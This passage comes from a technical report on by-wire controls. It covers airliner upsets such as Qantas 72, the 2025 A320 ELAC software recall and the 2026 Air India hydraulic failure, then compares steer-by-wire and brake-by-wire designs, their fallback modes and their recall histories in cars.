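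At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were hurt. Twelve people had serious injuries, and another 39 received hospital treatment. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first dive.

The other two air-data units worked normally throughout, so the primary computers had enough good data to reject the bad data. The ATSB traced the dive to the way the computers processed angle-of-attack data. They normally averaged the values from units 1 and 2 and used unit 3 as a check. If the value from unit 1 or 2 suddenly differed from the others, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This dealt with a single spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through as the stored value expired. All three primary computers used the same method, so having three did not help.

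The air-data unit had probably labelled the value of another measurement as angle of attack. The ATSB never found what triggered the error. It considered a software bug, a hardware fault, vibration, temperature and electromagnetic interference, including from a naval radio station near Learmonth, and judged each unlikely. It had too little evidence to decide whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip. The same unit had malfunctioned in 2006, and a different one did so in December 2008, but neither malfunction led to a dive.

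Regulators acted before investigators understood the fault. The ATSB lists three European emergency directives between November 2008 and January 2009, each requiring crews to follow a revised procedure. Airbus later redesigned the software that processed the angle of attack, and the maker of the air-data unit changed its self-test to make it more likely to detect the problem.

The ATSB classed the failure as "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic", and found its frequency acceptable under the certification rules. The failure had altered an aircraft's flight path once in 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, compared with a guideline of 10⁻⁷ for hazardous failures. But one event is too few to estimate the true rate precisely. Under the usual statistical assumptions, the rate could be as high as about 2 × 10⁻⁷ at 95% confidence, twice the guideline. Nobody could have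 calculated the rate in advance, because the design reviews, safety assessment and simulations of 1991 and 1992 had all missed the flaw.

In 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 had a similar upset while climbing out of Perth, pitching up and gaining about 3,000 feet. A software error had allowed its air-data unit to use an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier, so the flight computers acted on false data, as they had on the Qantas flight.

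### The A320 computer recall of 2025

JetBlue Flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark on 30 October 2025, was cruising at 35,000 feet in clear, smooth air when its nose dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and the crew diverted to Tampa. *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025), from NTSB Reports, an independent site that republishes American investigation records, lists 22 injuries, all minor, among the 124 people on board.

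The suspect part was an elevator aileron computer, or ELAC. An A320 has two, which send commands to the elevators and ailerons. JetBlue's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, attributed the problem to ELAC 2. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the descent after four or five seconds. According to the French investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the drop probably happened as control passed from one ELAC to the other. If so, the redundancy worked in that a healthy computer took over, but the switch was too slow or too rough to protect the people in the cabin.

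Airbus examined the design and found a wider problem. On 28 November it told airlines that one version of the computer, ELAC B running software standard L104, was vulnerable when exposed to solar flares. It warned that in the worst case the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. AeroMorning reports that neither the same hardware with earlier software nor a newer ELAC model was affected.

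European and American regulators issued emergency directives the same day. Airlines had to fix each affected aircraft before its next flight, though it could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place that could do the work. They had to either reinstall the previous software, L103+, or replace the computer. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 American aircraft covered by the rule would need work, at three hours of labour, or $255, each. Worldwide, about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. Days after the order, Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported that fewer than 100 still needed the change.

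A single software release had thus put the same weakness into thousands of aircraft, but reversing it was far easier than fixing a mechanical defect in as many aircraft would have been. Regulators had ordered changes to the ELAC's software before. A rule on the US Department of Transportation's website replaces directives from 2003 and 2005 that had already required new ELAC standards.

#### Was radiation the cause?

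High-energy particles from space can change a 0 to a 1, or the reverse, in a computer's memory or processor. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, suspects that this happens quite often at cruising altitude, usually without consequences. The main defence is voting among several channels, and software can add a second defence. On the A380's landing-gear system, Daniels and colleagues kept three copies of every critical value so that the program could detect and restore a corrupted copy.

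A software update cannot change how often particles hit a chip. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, an engineers' mailing-list discussion, Peter Ladkin (2025) could at first see only one way for new software to make a computer more vulnerable, by removing defences that the old version had. Daniels guesses that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check and whose own code had too little protection. According to the URL of a FlightGlobal article linked in the discussion, the update was designed to protect against in-flight loss of control. If both are right, a new safety function introduced the weakness.

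The American investigation was still open at its last published update, a preliminary report of 29 January 2026. That report cites Airbus's concern about the ELAC's software design as a "possible contributing factor" and does not name radiation as the cause. *Single event upset*, from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, does attribute the event to radiation. It also describes a powerful solar eruption on 11 November, which could not have affected the flight because it came almost two weeks later.

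Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus offer a different explanation. Their complaint alleges that JetBlue knew of a recurring fault during ELAC switchovers, and points out that the French notice mentions a switchover but not radiation, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. This omission is weak evidence against radiation, because the notice only relays the Americans' first notification, from before Airbus published its analysis. The two explanations are compatible, since a corrupted value could have caused the fault that led to the switchover.

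### The Air India upset of 2026

On 4 August 2026 an Air India A320neo flying from Phuket to Delhi lost the use of its elevators and ailerons for about four seconds at 36,000 feet. India's accident investigators, the AAIB, published their *Preliminary Report* a month later. According to the summary in Times of Oman's *Air India Phuket-Delhi flight* (2026), the flight-control system detected the loss of one hydraulic system and, within four seconds, the loss of the other two. The aircraft rose 372 feet and then dropped. Twenty-four people needed medical attention, four of them for serious injuries.

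*Airbus flags hydraulics failure in AI2379 plunge* (Raj, 2026) describes an Airbus analysis of a hydraulic failure on an A320. According to the analysis, the co-pilot correctly pushed the stick forward when a stall warning sounded, but the aircraft did not respond until the hydraulic systems recovered. The A320's mechanical backup could not have helped, because the stabilizer and rudder it controls depend on the same three hydraulic systems.

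Investigators have not established why all three systems dropped out together. A pump that lets one system pressurize another had been out of service since 28 July, which the rules allowed. Telangana Today (2026) reports that Airbus found that at least two pressure switches showed low pressure and that this led to the loss of the actuators. Airbus asked Air India to inspect the switches and wiring as well as the hydraulics. If pressure was really lost, this was a failure of the power supply. If the switches gave false readings, the electronics may have shut off actuators that could still work, much as the Qantas computers reacted to a stall that was not happening.

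### What the accident statistics can show

Airbus publishes accident statistics that divide jets into four generations. The fourth consists of fly-by-wire aircraft with flight-envelope protection, including the Boeing 777 and 787. The third has electronic displays and navigation computers but mostly conventional controls. In editions from the late 2010s, the fourth generation averaged about 0.1 fatal accidents per million flights over its lifetime, and the third about 0.2. For fatal accidents in which the crew lost control in flight, the fourth generation's rate was about three-quarters lower than the third's.

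These figures rule out fly-by-wire having made airliners much more dangerous. They don't isolate its effect, because newer aircraft also have better engines and ground-proximity warnings, and may fly for different airlines under different regulators. A fairer comparison is between the A320 and the Boeing 737 Next Generation, which is similar in size and use but still has cables running from the cockpit controls. Boeing's annual summaries put both at roughly one fatal hull loss per 10 million departures, so this comparison shows no large advantage or disadvantage for fly-by-wire. Airbus's figures count the later 737 MAX, whose two fatal crashes involved software that moved the stabilizer, as third-generation, which widens the gap between the generations.

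The statistics also don't separate the effects of electronic signalling from those of the protections that software makes possible. The fall in loss-of-control accidents is probably due more to the protections, and an aircraft can have those and a mechanical backup too. The A320 family has both and accounts for a large share of fourth-generation flights, so the fourth-generation average is weak evidence about removing the mechanical path altogether. Among large airliners, only the A380, A350 and 787 provide evidence on that, and they have made far fewer flights. Through 2025, investigators had not traced a fatal crash of any of the three to a loss of flight controls. That is encouraging, but fatal-accident rates leave out events like the Qantas and JetBlue upsets, in which nobody died.

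### How far the result carries over to cars

Airline pilots practise failures in simulators, fly in pairs and have written procedures for degraded control laws. Even so, the Air France crew did not cope with a change of control law. A car driver gets no such training and may not know that the steering has a reduced-performance mode, so the car has to handle the same kind of change with less help from the driver.

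Airliners and cars differ as much in how they are maintained. Regulators could bar every affected A320 from its next flight until it was fixed, and airlines had mechanics ready to do the work. Private owners service cars irregularly, and many keep driving after a recall notice. An airliner is also expensive enough to include nine processors, four actuator-control units and backup cables, while a carmaker has to provide redundancy in a product that costs less than a thousandth as much.

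The largest difference between aircraft and cars may be the time available to recover. JetBlue's autopilot had four or five seconds, and the aircraft lost 100 feet from an altitude of 35,000. A car travelling at 100 km/h and heading 2 degrees off the direction of its lane drifts sideways at about 1 metre per second. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and the lane 3.5 metres, it has 0.85 metres to spare on each side and crosses the line in less than a second. Aircraft have so little room only near the ground, as at Tallinn.

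Unlike an aircraft, a car can stop when its controls fail. The Qantas crew had to keep flying for 50 minutes with computers they no longer trusted, while a car with failing steering may need its spare channel for only seconds if the road is clear and the brakes work. Steering a car is also simpler than controlling an aircraft. A basic steer-by-wire system needs no equivalent of stall protection, the function that caused the Qantas dive, although makers add similar risks when they let automated lane-keeping or emergency-swerve systems steer the car.

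Car fleets also accumulate hours much faster than aircraft fleets. A million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, accumulate 300 million hours. A flaw that appeared as rarely as the one on Qantas Flight 72, once in 28 million hours, would appear about 11 times a year among those cars.

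## Steer-by-wire cars and steering recalls

Cars have a much shorter record with by-wire steering than airliners do with fly-by-wire. Infiniti sold the first steer-by-wire model in 2013, but most of the others have been on the road for less than two years. The record so far consists of two small recalls and scattered complaints from owners.

### From the driver's hands to the road wheels

The motors at the rack and the steering wheel each need a control loop. *A Kalman Filter-Based Disturbance Observer for Steer-by-Wire Systems* (Beving, Marxen and colleagues, 2025) describes the two loops as coupled, because each uses measurements from the other.

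The loop at the rack starts with the measured angle of the steering wheel. The software divides this angle by a steering ratio that depends on the car's speed:

δ = θ / i(v)

Here θ is the angle of the steering wheel, δ is the angle of the road wheels and i(v) is the ratio at speed v. In an ordinary car the gears fix the ratio, so it stays roughly the same at all speeds.

The ratio in the NIO ET9, a Chinese luxury saloon, goes as low as 6:1, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). At high speed it returns to a conventional 14:1, as ChinaEVHome's *China Issues Steer-by-Wire Standard with NIO Leading Implementation* reports. The steering wheel turns 240 degrees to each side, or two-thirds of a turn. In a car park, full lock therefore gives

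240° / 6 = 40°

at the road wheels, and the driver never has to change hands. On a motorway, a small correction of 3 degrees gives

3° / 14 ≈ 0.2°

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), that 0.2-degree angle accelerates the car sideways at about 1.1 m/s², assuming the axles are 3 metres apart and the tyres do not slip. With the parking ratio, the same hand movement would produce 2.6 m/s², enough to startle the driver and passengers. The software therefore needs a reliable speed signal, because a false reading of walking pace on a motorway would more than double the car's response to the driver's steering.

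The second half of the loop is the rack actuator, whose motor pushes the rack until the road wheels reach the calculated angle. Dongfeng, a Chinese carmaker whose first car with its own steer-by-wire system won approval in June 2026, reports a steering delay of under 40 milliseconds, according to IT之家's *转向手感也可以OTA* (2026). At 30 metres per second, a car travels 1.2 metres in 40 milliseconds. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, it would travel 3 metres before the wheels responded. If it were already pointing 2 degrees away from the direction of its lane, it would drift about 10 centimetres further sideways over those 3 metres.

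Delay does more harm when the driver is correcting a skid and has to steer quickly one way and then the other. Beving and colleagues put deliberate steering movements below 2 hertz, or two full left-right cycles per second. At that limit, the driver reverses direction every quarter of a second, so a 100-millisecond delay takes up 40% of each swing and a 40-millisecond delay takes up 16%. During the delay, the road wheels are still following the old command while the driver is making the next one.

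### How software recreates road feel

In an ordinary car, the tyres resist being turned, and the shaft carries some of that resistance to the driver's hands. The steering goes light on ice because the tyres have little grip. Without a shaft, the software has to estimate the force at the rack and reproduce a suitable part of it at the steering wheel.

The rack motor can serve as the measuring instrument. Chris Mantzios, a steering-feel specialist at the supplier ZF, explains the method in a video covered by The Autopian's *Here’s What Manufacturing Experts Found*. The motor applies as much torque as it needs to reach the commanded position, so a heavier load makes it work harder. Engineers can calculate the torque from the motor's electric current and then estimate the rack force, in simplified form, as

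F = G·T − F_friction − m·a

G·T is the push that the gears produce from motor torque T. Part of it overcomes friction, part accelerates the moving parts, which have mass m, and the rest balances the force from the tyres. Suppose the rack moves at a steady speed, the motor produces 4 newton-metres, and the gears turn each newton-metre into 1,500 newtons. The total push is 6,000 newtons. If friction accounts for 500, the tyres are resisting with 5,500.

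The software then converts the rack force into a torque for the driver. In ordinary power steering, a "boost curve" sets how much the motor helps for a given effort by the driver. Mantzios's system uses the curve in reverse to calculate from the rack force how much effort the driver would have felt. The motor at the steering wheel produces that torque.

Friction is the difficult term, because stuck parts can absorb a change in torque without moving. Beving and colleagues studied a similar problem when they tried to estimate the torque from a driver's arms without a torque sensor, which they consider too costly for production cars. Their Kalman filter predicts how the mechanism will move, compares the prediction with the measured motion of the motor, and corrects the estimate according to how uncertain the prediction and measurement are. In simulation, the estimate lagged by about 14 milliseconds.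 A version that modelled friction more realistically did better as parts began to slide. They did not test the filter in a car.

Such an estimate can be used to separate deliberate steering from the passive weight of the driver's arms. On cobbles, the arms resist the shaking of the steering wheel, and the software could register this resistance as steering. Mercedes-Benz also filters out the rapid vibrations caused by road texture, according to Vehicle Dynamics International's *Mercedes-Benz introduces steer-by-wire on updated EQS* (2026). Too much filtering, however, could hide a change in grip that the driver would have felt through a steering shaft.

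The steering wheel also needs an artificial end stop, since nothing else prevents the driver from turning it once the road wheels reach full lock. IT之家 reports a torque of 35 newton-metres for Dongfeng's end stop. At the rim of an ordinary steering wheel, that is a force of nearly 200 newtons, about the weight of 20 kilograms.

### What the production cars have left after a fault

The Infiniti Q50 has the most conservative layout, the "intermediate" kind with a backup steering column and a clutch. Once the clutch closes, the driver can steer by muscle power no matter how many electronic channels have failed.

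Tesla's Cybertruck has no such column. Munro & Associates, an American company that takes cars apart to study how they are built, found two motors on the truck's front steering rack. Each has its own position sensor, and a third sensor determines which reading to use if the first two differ. The Autopian also reports two cables from the steering wheel, and quotes a ZF representative on the need for two power supplies. The truck's 48-volt network helps keep the wiring thin by reducing the current. A motor that uses 960 watts draws 80 amperes at 12 volts but only 20 at 48 volts.

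When the Cybertruck's electronics detect a possible fault, the truck displays an alert, sounds a chime and gradually reduces drive torque. On the *Steering Wheel* page of its owner's manual, Tesla tells drivers to pull over and try restarting the vehicle. If that fails, they can select an override that allows low-speed manoeuvring onto a flatbed truck. Tesla adds that the alert means one of the redundant systems may have a problem, not that steering has been lost.

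The manual page describes no separate mode for a second fault. Judging by the layout, the truck may keep steering after two faults in different places, such as a motor and a position sensor. If both front motors or both power supplies fail, turning the steering wheel has no effect on the front wheels. The rear wheels also steer, but with much less redundancy.

The steer-by-wire system in the Mercedes-Benz EQS has two control units and two signal paths. Mercedes-Benz says that if the system fails completely, the car can still be steered with the rear wheels and by selective braking. Vehicle Dynamics International notes that buyers of steer-by-wire must also take rear-axle steering, which turns the rear wheels up to 10 degrees. Both backups need electricity, and neither can turn the car as tightly as the front wheels can.

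ZF also worked with NIO on the ET9, which won Chinese approval in November 2024, with volume deliveries due to start in March 2025. ChinaEVHome's article mainly covers approval, cabin space and handling, and does not describe how the car behaves after a fault. ChinaEVHome also reports that the road wheels can turn with little movement of the steering wheel during automated parking, and that the system changes steering states within 500 milliseconds. A car moving at a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second travels 70 centimetres in 500 milliseconds.

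Lexus offers steer-by-wire on the RZ, an electric crossover. The system also has no backup steering shaft and relies on redundant electronics with a reserve power supply.

The newest system in the comparison comes from the supplier Nexteer, which started series production for an unnamed Chinese carmaker in 2026. Leggett (2026), in *Nexteer puts steer-by-wire into series production*, reports that Nexteer describes the car as the first production passenger vehicle with a "full drive‑by‑wire chassis". Nexteer promises "no loss of steering function" after a single fault, but not after a second, and the system's certification to ASIL D does not mean that the car can survive every pair of faults.

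| Car and first year | After one electronic fault | After a second |
|---|---|---|
| Infiniti Q50, 2013 | Steering through the backup column, if the clutch closes | The column still works |
| Tesla Cybertruck, 2023 | The remaining motor, sensors or cable, with reduced drive torque | Depends on the combination; no front steering if both motors or both supplies fail |
| NIO ET9, 2025 | Redundant electronics; no detailed public account | No public account |
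| Lexus RZ, 2025 | Redundant electronics and reserve power | No public account |
| Mercedes EQS, 2026 | The other signal path or control unit | If the front steering is lost, rear-wheel steering and braking of individual wheels |
| Chinese car with Nexteer steering, 2026 | The other controller, supply or actuation path, with full steering | No public claim |

In March 2026 Internet Info Agency listed the IM LS8, Li Auto L9 Livis, NIO ES9 and XPeng GX as upcoming steer-by-wire models. It also said the LS8 had a lower failure rate than conventional steering but gave no figure. Because the LS8 had not yet gone on sale, that rate could only be a prediction, which depends on the assumptions about shared failures discussed earlier.

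### Infiniti's two steering recalls

In November 2013, the year the Q50 went on sale, Infiniti's parent company, Nissan, recalled 23 of the cars in the United States because of an error in a software update. Nissan's *Defect Information Report* (2013) explains that dealers had installed the update to correct the calibration of the steering assistance. The steering motors need more current in cold weather, but the new software could cut off the current if the engine compartment reached freezing temperatures. It could also delay the mechanical backup.

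The steel column was intact, but the driver could use it only after the clutch closed. A single software error could therefore disable the electronic steering and hold back the mechanical backup. The Canadian notice, summarized in Guideautoweb's *Infiniti Steering Recall #2013410*, covers three cars and describes the result as a loss of steering.

Nissan identified a faulty car in Canada between 8 and 12 November and decided on 13 November that the defect affected safety. It phoned the owners, told them not to drive, and arranged to tow the cars and lend them other cars. This was practical for 23 cars, but it would have been much harder if a million cars had received the same update overnight.

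The second recall, in June 2016, covered 28,182 Q50s. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 16V-430* (2016), the fault could occur only if the driver had parked with the wheels turned well to one side and the battery was down to about 7 volts when the engine next started. The software could then miscalculate the steering ratio and shift the neutral position. The steering wheel would sit visibly off-centre, and the car's steering response and turning circle would change.

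A warning lamp came on, but the driver could still set off. The electronics kept steering, but incorrectly, and a backup column is most useful in other kinds of failure. In an ordinary car, a weak battery cannot change the steering ratio.

Nissan knew of only two reports that might involve the defect. After the first, in October 2015, it did not consider the problem a safety defect but changed the software in new cars that December. After the second, it tested a car, reproduced the shift and recalled the older cars "out of an abundance of caution", again using new software as the repair.

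### Complaints about newer cars

Tesla had recalled the Cybertruck several times by the end of 2025, but not for its steer-by-wire system. The ET9, RZ and EQS also appear to have had no steer-by-wire recall so far, though these cars are too new for that to be strong evidence of reliability.

Cybertruck owners have reported steering faults. Edmunds, a car-review site, had one at a racetrack with a truck it had bought. After the staff accepted an on-screen override, the rear-axle steering did not work and the truck limited its speed, as designed, to 4 mph. About 30 minutes later, it started and drove normally without a repair, and faults that clear this way can be hard to trace.

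Some owners describe worse failures. Motor1 relays a Torque News writer's report that the steering failed at 85 mph, the truck lost all power and the ability to steer was "almost gone". In CarComplaintData's *2024 TESLA CYBERTRUCK Steering Problems*, a collection of owners' complaints, one driver describes a truck that rolled backwards at an intersection and would not steer, and lists warnings about traction control, stability control and emergency braking.

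Nobody has independently confirmed these accounts. Several systems stopping together would be consistent with a power or communications fault, but a single fault could also have triggered many alerts. An owner usually cannot tell whether the steering has failed, become less responsive or only lost a backup component. The vehicle's stored data could show what happened.

### Two recalls of ordinary steering in 2026

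Cars with steering columns have had far larger recalls. On 29 October 2026 Honda filed a recall for 635,808 vehicles, including certain Acura TLXs, Acura MDXs and Honda Pilots from model years 2021 to 2025. A software error can shut off the power steering, even while the car is going straight. Daily Voice's *Dangerous Steering Problem Prompts Massive Recall Of 635K Hondas, Acuras* (2026) reports 146 warranty claims, one injury and no deaths.

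Honda had described the same kind of failure in an earlier recall. Wrongly calibrated software could switch off the steering assistance and turn on warning lights, leaving the driver to steer with more effort, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V582* (2025). Honda calls this a "failsafe mode".

False alarms can cause the same loss of assistance. In April 2026 Japan's transport ministry, MLIT (2026), listed a recall of Volkswagen Golfs whose fault detector could register vibration in a hot steering motor as a failure. The car then switched off a working motor. In a steer-by-wire car, the same error would shut down a working channel. It could shut down both channels if they used the same detector and ran equally hot.

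In September 2026, Volkswagen recalled 208,724 vehicles in the United States for a mechanical fault with more serious consequences. The recall covers the 2018 Tiguan, the 2018 and 2019 Atlas and the 2019 to 2021 Audi Q3. According to Daily Voice's *Steering Control Could Fail In 200K+ Recalled VW, Audi Vehicles* (2026), moisture can corrode one of the bolts that hold the steering rack in place. If the bolt breaks, the rack is held at only one point, and the extra strain can break its housing. The driver can then lose steering altogether.

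This failure occurs at the rack, which the steering column turns, so having a column does not protect against it. Most steer-by-wire cars still have a rack bolted to the car, so corrosion could disable their steering in the same way. Volkswagen found in tests that the housing would most likely break during parking or at low speed, when the steering load is highest. Drivers may hear rattling or knocking first. The company knew of no crashes or injuries, and dealers will fit stronger, corrosion-resistant bolts.

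The recall extends well beyond the United States, but published totals conflict. 东方财富网's *知名车企，宣布召回* (2026) gives a total of about 2.86 million cars worldwide, 960,000 of them in Germany, citing a statement from a German regulator. Three days later, 杭州网's *大众因转向系统风险全球召回400万辆* (2026) reported about 4 million, citing the German newspaper *Handelsblatt*. The 杭州网 article also includes a breakdown by brand, attributed to the same regulator, that adds up to at least 3.9 million.

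The software fault made Honda's cars harder to steer, while the corroded bolt could leave a Volkswagen with no steering. In a steer-by-wire car without a steering column, a software fault that switched off every channel could be as serious as the broken bolt, and it might happen at motorway speed.

### Why recall counts cannot rank the two technologies

Recall totals mostly reflect how many cars share a part. Motor1's *Honda Recalls 1.7 Million Cars Over Increased 'Steering Difficulty'* reports that Honda recalled 1,693,199 cars for excessive friction in an ordinary steering gearbox. That is about 60 times as many as in the larger Infiniti recall, but Infiniti had sold steer-by-wire only as an option on one model. No company had made 1.7 million steer-by-wire cars at the time, so no steer-by-wire recall could have been that large.

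A recall also counts all cars that might fail, whether or not they have. Volkswagen expected about 1% of its recalled American cars, or roughly 2,100, to have the defect. Nissan put the figure at 100% for both Infiniti recalls because every car had the faulty software, but a driver would notice the fault only under certain conditions.

Dividing reports by cars does not make the Nissan and Honda figures comparable. Nissan had two reports among 28,182 cars, or one in about 14,000, while Honda had 146 warranty claims among 635,808, or one in about 4,400. On these figures, steer-by-wire looks about three times as reliable, but a technical report differs from a warranty claim, the cars had been on the road for different lengths of time, and the faults differed in severity. A loss of assistance and a shifted steering centre are less dangerous than a total loss of steering.

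Differences in age can also make comparisons of recall records misleading. The Volkswagens in the American recall were about five to eight model years old, long enough for water to corrode a bolt. Most steer-by-wire cars are younger, and their connectors, seals and backup batteries have been through fewer winters. A clean record today is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the same cars will be in ten years.

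In a steer-by-wire car, electronics can report the loss of one backup while the steering still works, so sensitive monitoring may generate many complaints about faults that never endangered anyone. A corroding bolt in a conventional car may go unnoticed until it starts to rattle. Makers also differ in how quickly they act. Honda received the first report of its problem in November 2021 but did not decide it was a safety risk until October 2026, whereas Nissan took days in 2013.

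A fair comparison would count complete losses of steering per hour of driving, separately from losses of assistance and from warnings. Suppose 50,000 steer-by-wire cars each drove 300 hours a year for two years, with no complete loss of steering. That would be 30 million hours, but under the usual statistical assumptions the true rate could still be as high as 10⁻⁷ per hour at 95% confidence, ten times the ASIL D target for random hardware faults. Showing that the cars met the target would take about 300 million hours without such a loss, or 20 years for the same fleet, and makers would have to record every event.

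The Q50 and EQS could offer a better comparison, because both have been available with either kind of steering. Comparing cars of the same model and age would remove many differences in build quality, maintenance and reporting, though buyers who choose steer-by-wire may drive differently. Sales of a single model could be enough to show a large difference in common faults, but probably not in something as rare as a complete loss of steering.

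## Brake-by-wire, electronic throttles and their recalls

Carmakers have been slower to give up the mechanical fallback in brakes than in steering. Millions of cars brake electronically in normal use, but almost all of them keep a hydraulic push-through. Cars without one reached customers only in 2026. Carmakers removed the accelerator cable much earlier and with little debate, because an engine that loses its throttle signal can drop to idle, whereas a car that loses its brake signal cannot stop.

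### From vacuum booster to wheel motors

The traditional brake booster needs no electricity. The engine draws air out of a chamber behind the brake pedal. When the driver presses the pedal, outside air enters on one side of a diaphragm and pushes it in the same direction as the foot. A total electrical failure usually stops the engine, but the chamber holds enough vacuum to assist one or two more presses of the pedal. After that, the brake fluid transmits only the force of the driver's foot.

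In an electrohydraulic system, the driver's foot normally pushes fluid into a small spring-loaded chamber, the pedal simulator, instead of to the brakes. The simulator provides the resistance that drivers expect. Sensors measure the pedal's movement, and a computer uses a pump or a motor-driven piston to build pressure at the wheels. Electric current keeps the valves between the pedal and the wheels closed. If the power fails, springs open these valves and the driver can push fluid to the brakes by foot. This hydraulic push-through takes more force and a longer pedal stroke, because nothing boosts the driver's effort.

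In an electromechanical, or "dry", brake, a motor at each wheel squeezes the pads through gears and a screw. If one motor or one power supply fails, the others can still slow the car. After a total electrical failure, neither the pedal nor an electric parking brake can slow it. The older hand lever pulled a cable, which provided a separate mechanical fallback, but many new cars no longer have one, whatever type of main brakes they use.

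Some makers combine electromechanical and hydraulic brakes. In January 2025 the supplier ZF announced an order covering almost five million vehicles, with electromechanical brakes at the rear and hydraulic ones at the front. A car's weight shifts forward under braking, so the front brakes provide most of the stopping force, and this layout keeps the push-through where it is most useful.

The Chinese carmaker Li Auto considered the same "wet front, dry rear" layout and rejected it. In *Li Auto uses the Li L9 Livis to make its case*, Liu Liguo, the company's head of vehicle electric R&D, gave Cheng two reasons, neither of which concerns what happens after a total loss of power: the mixture was harder to maintain, and it prevented Li Auto from moving all the control software away from the wheels.

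Electromechanical brakes react in 80 to 100 milliseconds, compared with about 150 for electrohydraulic brakes, according to All About Industries. At 100 km/h, that difference shortens the stopping distance by 1.4 to 1.9 metres. Liu claims a reduction of more than two metres on the same tyres and road, and says anti-lock control can also be more precise. The gain is small, but drivers would get it in every emergency stop, while the push-through matters only after a rare failure.

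### Stopping distance on the fallback

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 13-H* (2023), the UN braking rule for passenger cars, requires a car in working order to decelerate by at least 6.43 m/s² in a test from 100 km/h, and by at least 2.44 m/s² after a failure in the main system. In both tests the force on the pedal must be between 65 and 500 newtons (roughly the weight of 50 kilograms at the upper limit).

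At a constant deceleration *a*, a car travelling at speed *v* stops in a distance

d = v² / 2a

At 100 km/h, *v* is 27.8 m/s, which gives braking distances of about 60 metres for the working car and 158 metres for the car on its fallback. These figures leave out the driver's reaction and the time the brakes take to build up force. UNECE allows another 10 metres for the build-up, so the legal limits are 70 and 168 metres. At the 60-metre mark, where the working car stops, the car on its fallback is still travelling at 79 km/h.

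A good modern car can brake at about 10 m/s² on a dry road and stop in 39 metres, so a fallback that only meets the legal minimum of 2.44 m/s² may take four times the distance drivers expect. Deceleration also depends on how hard the driver presses the pedal. If a car only just met the minimum at 500 newtons and the driver pressed half as hard, the deceleration would fall to roughly 1.2 m/s² and the stopping distance would double to about 316 metres.

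The regulation requires a car whose brakes depend entirely on stored energy to have two completely independent energy reserves, each with its own transmission and warning device. Either reserve must be able to provide the 2.44 m/s² through at least two wheels. One reserve is enough if the driver's muscles can provide the same braking. UNECE assumes no more than one failure at a time. A fluid-free car must therefore keep some braking after losing one supply, but the rule sets no minimum for losing both, which would leave the car with no braking.

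According to Global China EV, China's brake standard has allowed electromechanical brakes since January 2026. It appears to use the same thresholds. Liu describes a mandatory warning when deceleration falls below 0.65 and a minimum of 0.25 after any failure. If these are fractions of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity, they come to 6.4 and 2.5 m/s².

### Mercedes-Benz's Sensotronic recalls

Mercedes-Benz and Bosch developed one of the first electrohydraulic systems, Sensotronic Brake Control. Just Auto dates its introduction to the 2001 SL and its first high-volume use to the 2002 E-Class. A pump stored fluid at about 150 bar, and electronics metered the pressure to each wheel. If the electronics failed, the driver's foot worked the front brakes directly.

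In May 2004 the company recalled about 680,000 cars worldwide, according to a news report that jim256 (2004) copied into *Recall Announced*, an owners' forum thread. Of these, 143,387 were in the United States. *Mercedes benz/sbc hydraulic unit*, a copy of NHTSA's record, explains that the pump motor could wear out in poorly serviced cars with very high mileage and frequent braking. The system then detected abnormal pressure and switched to the push-through, as its designers intended. The remedy began with an inspection of the hydraulic unit.

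A larger recall followed in 2005. DW's *DaimlerChrysler Recalls 1.3 Million Mercedes* (2005) describes it as the company's biggest to date, though it also covered voltage regulator checks and battery software updates. The dealer bulletin, Mercedes-Benz USA's *Installation of Ground Wires and Bracket to SBC Wiring Harness* (2005), covers about 194,828 cars in the United States and traces the brake fault to a ground-wire connection that could loosen over time. Dealers fitted a new wire and a bracket to hold it. Some pumps also failed early.

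The hydraulic backup worked in both recalls. *Mercedes-Benz Recall 2005070007 & 2005110* states that the driver could still stop the car by pressing the pedal harder and noticeably farther. In 2004 Mercedes-Benz acknowledged a "very small number" of complaints, and the recall summaries give no count of crashes. Without the hydraulic backup, the same loose wire could have left a driver with no brakes unless a second power supply took over.

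Sensotronic still failed commercially. Just Auto put the number of potentially defective systems at two per thousand cars and called that far too high. Meiners reported in *Mercedes drops brake-by-wire project* that the E-Class and CLS would return to conventional hydraulic brakes in mid-2006, and quoted a company insider on the system's cost and customers' loss of confidence. The SL apparently kept Sensotronic longer. A later warranty extension from Mercedes-Benz USA covers the system's parts for 25 years and includes SLs up to model year 2012.

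Meiners wrote that the decision apparently doomed brake-by-wire in cars. The technology survived because it suits hybrids and electric cars. Their drive motors recover energy by slowing the car, so a computer has to divide each braking request between the motors and the friction brakes. That is easier if the pedal does not press directly on the pads.

### Brake recalls since 2010

Later recalls of electronically controlled brakes have had quite different causes.

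| Recall | Number of cars | Fault | Reported crashes | Repair | Did the push-through work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Prius and related hybrids, 2010 | About 437,000 worldwide | Software briefly reduced braking when the anti-lock system acted on a bump or slippery patch | Four alleged, among 124 complaints to NHTSA | New software | The fault did not trigger it; pressing harder restored the braking |
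| Toyota Prius and Lexus HS 250h, 2013 | About 242,000 worldwide | Cracks in the pressure store could let nitrogen into the brake fluid | Toyota knew of none | Inspection and new parts | Available, but gas in the fluid could weaken it |
| BMW models with Continental's integrated brake, 2024 | About 1.5 million worldwide, including undelivered cars | Faulty electronics could end the brake assistance | BMW's announcement mentioned none | Diagnostic check, and a new brake unit where needed | Yes, with more effort |
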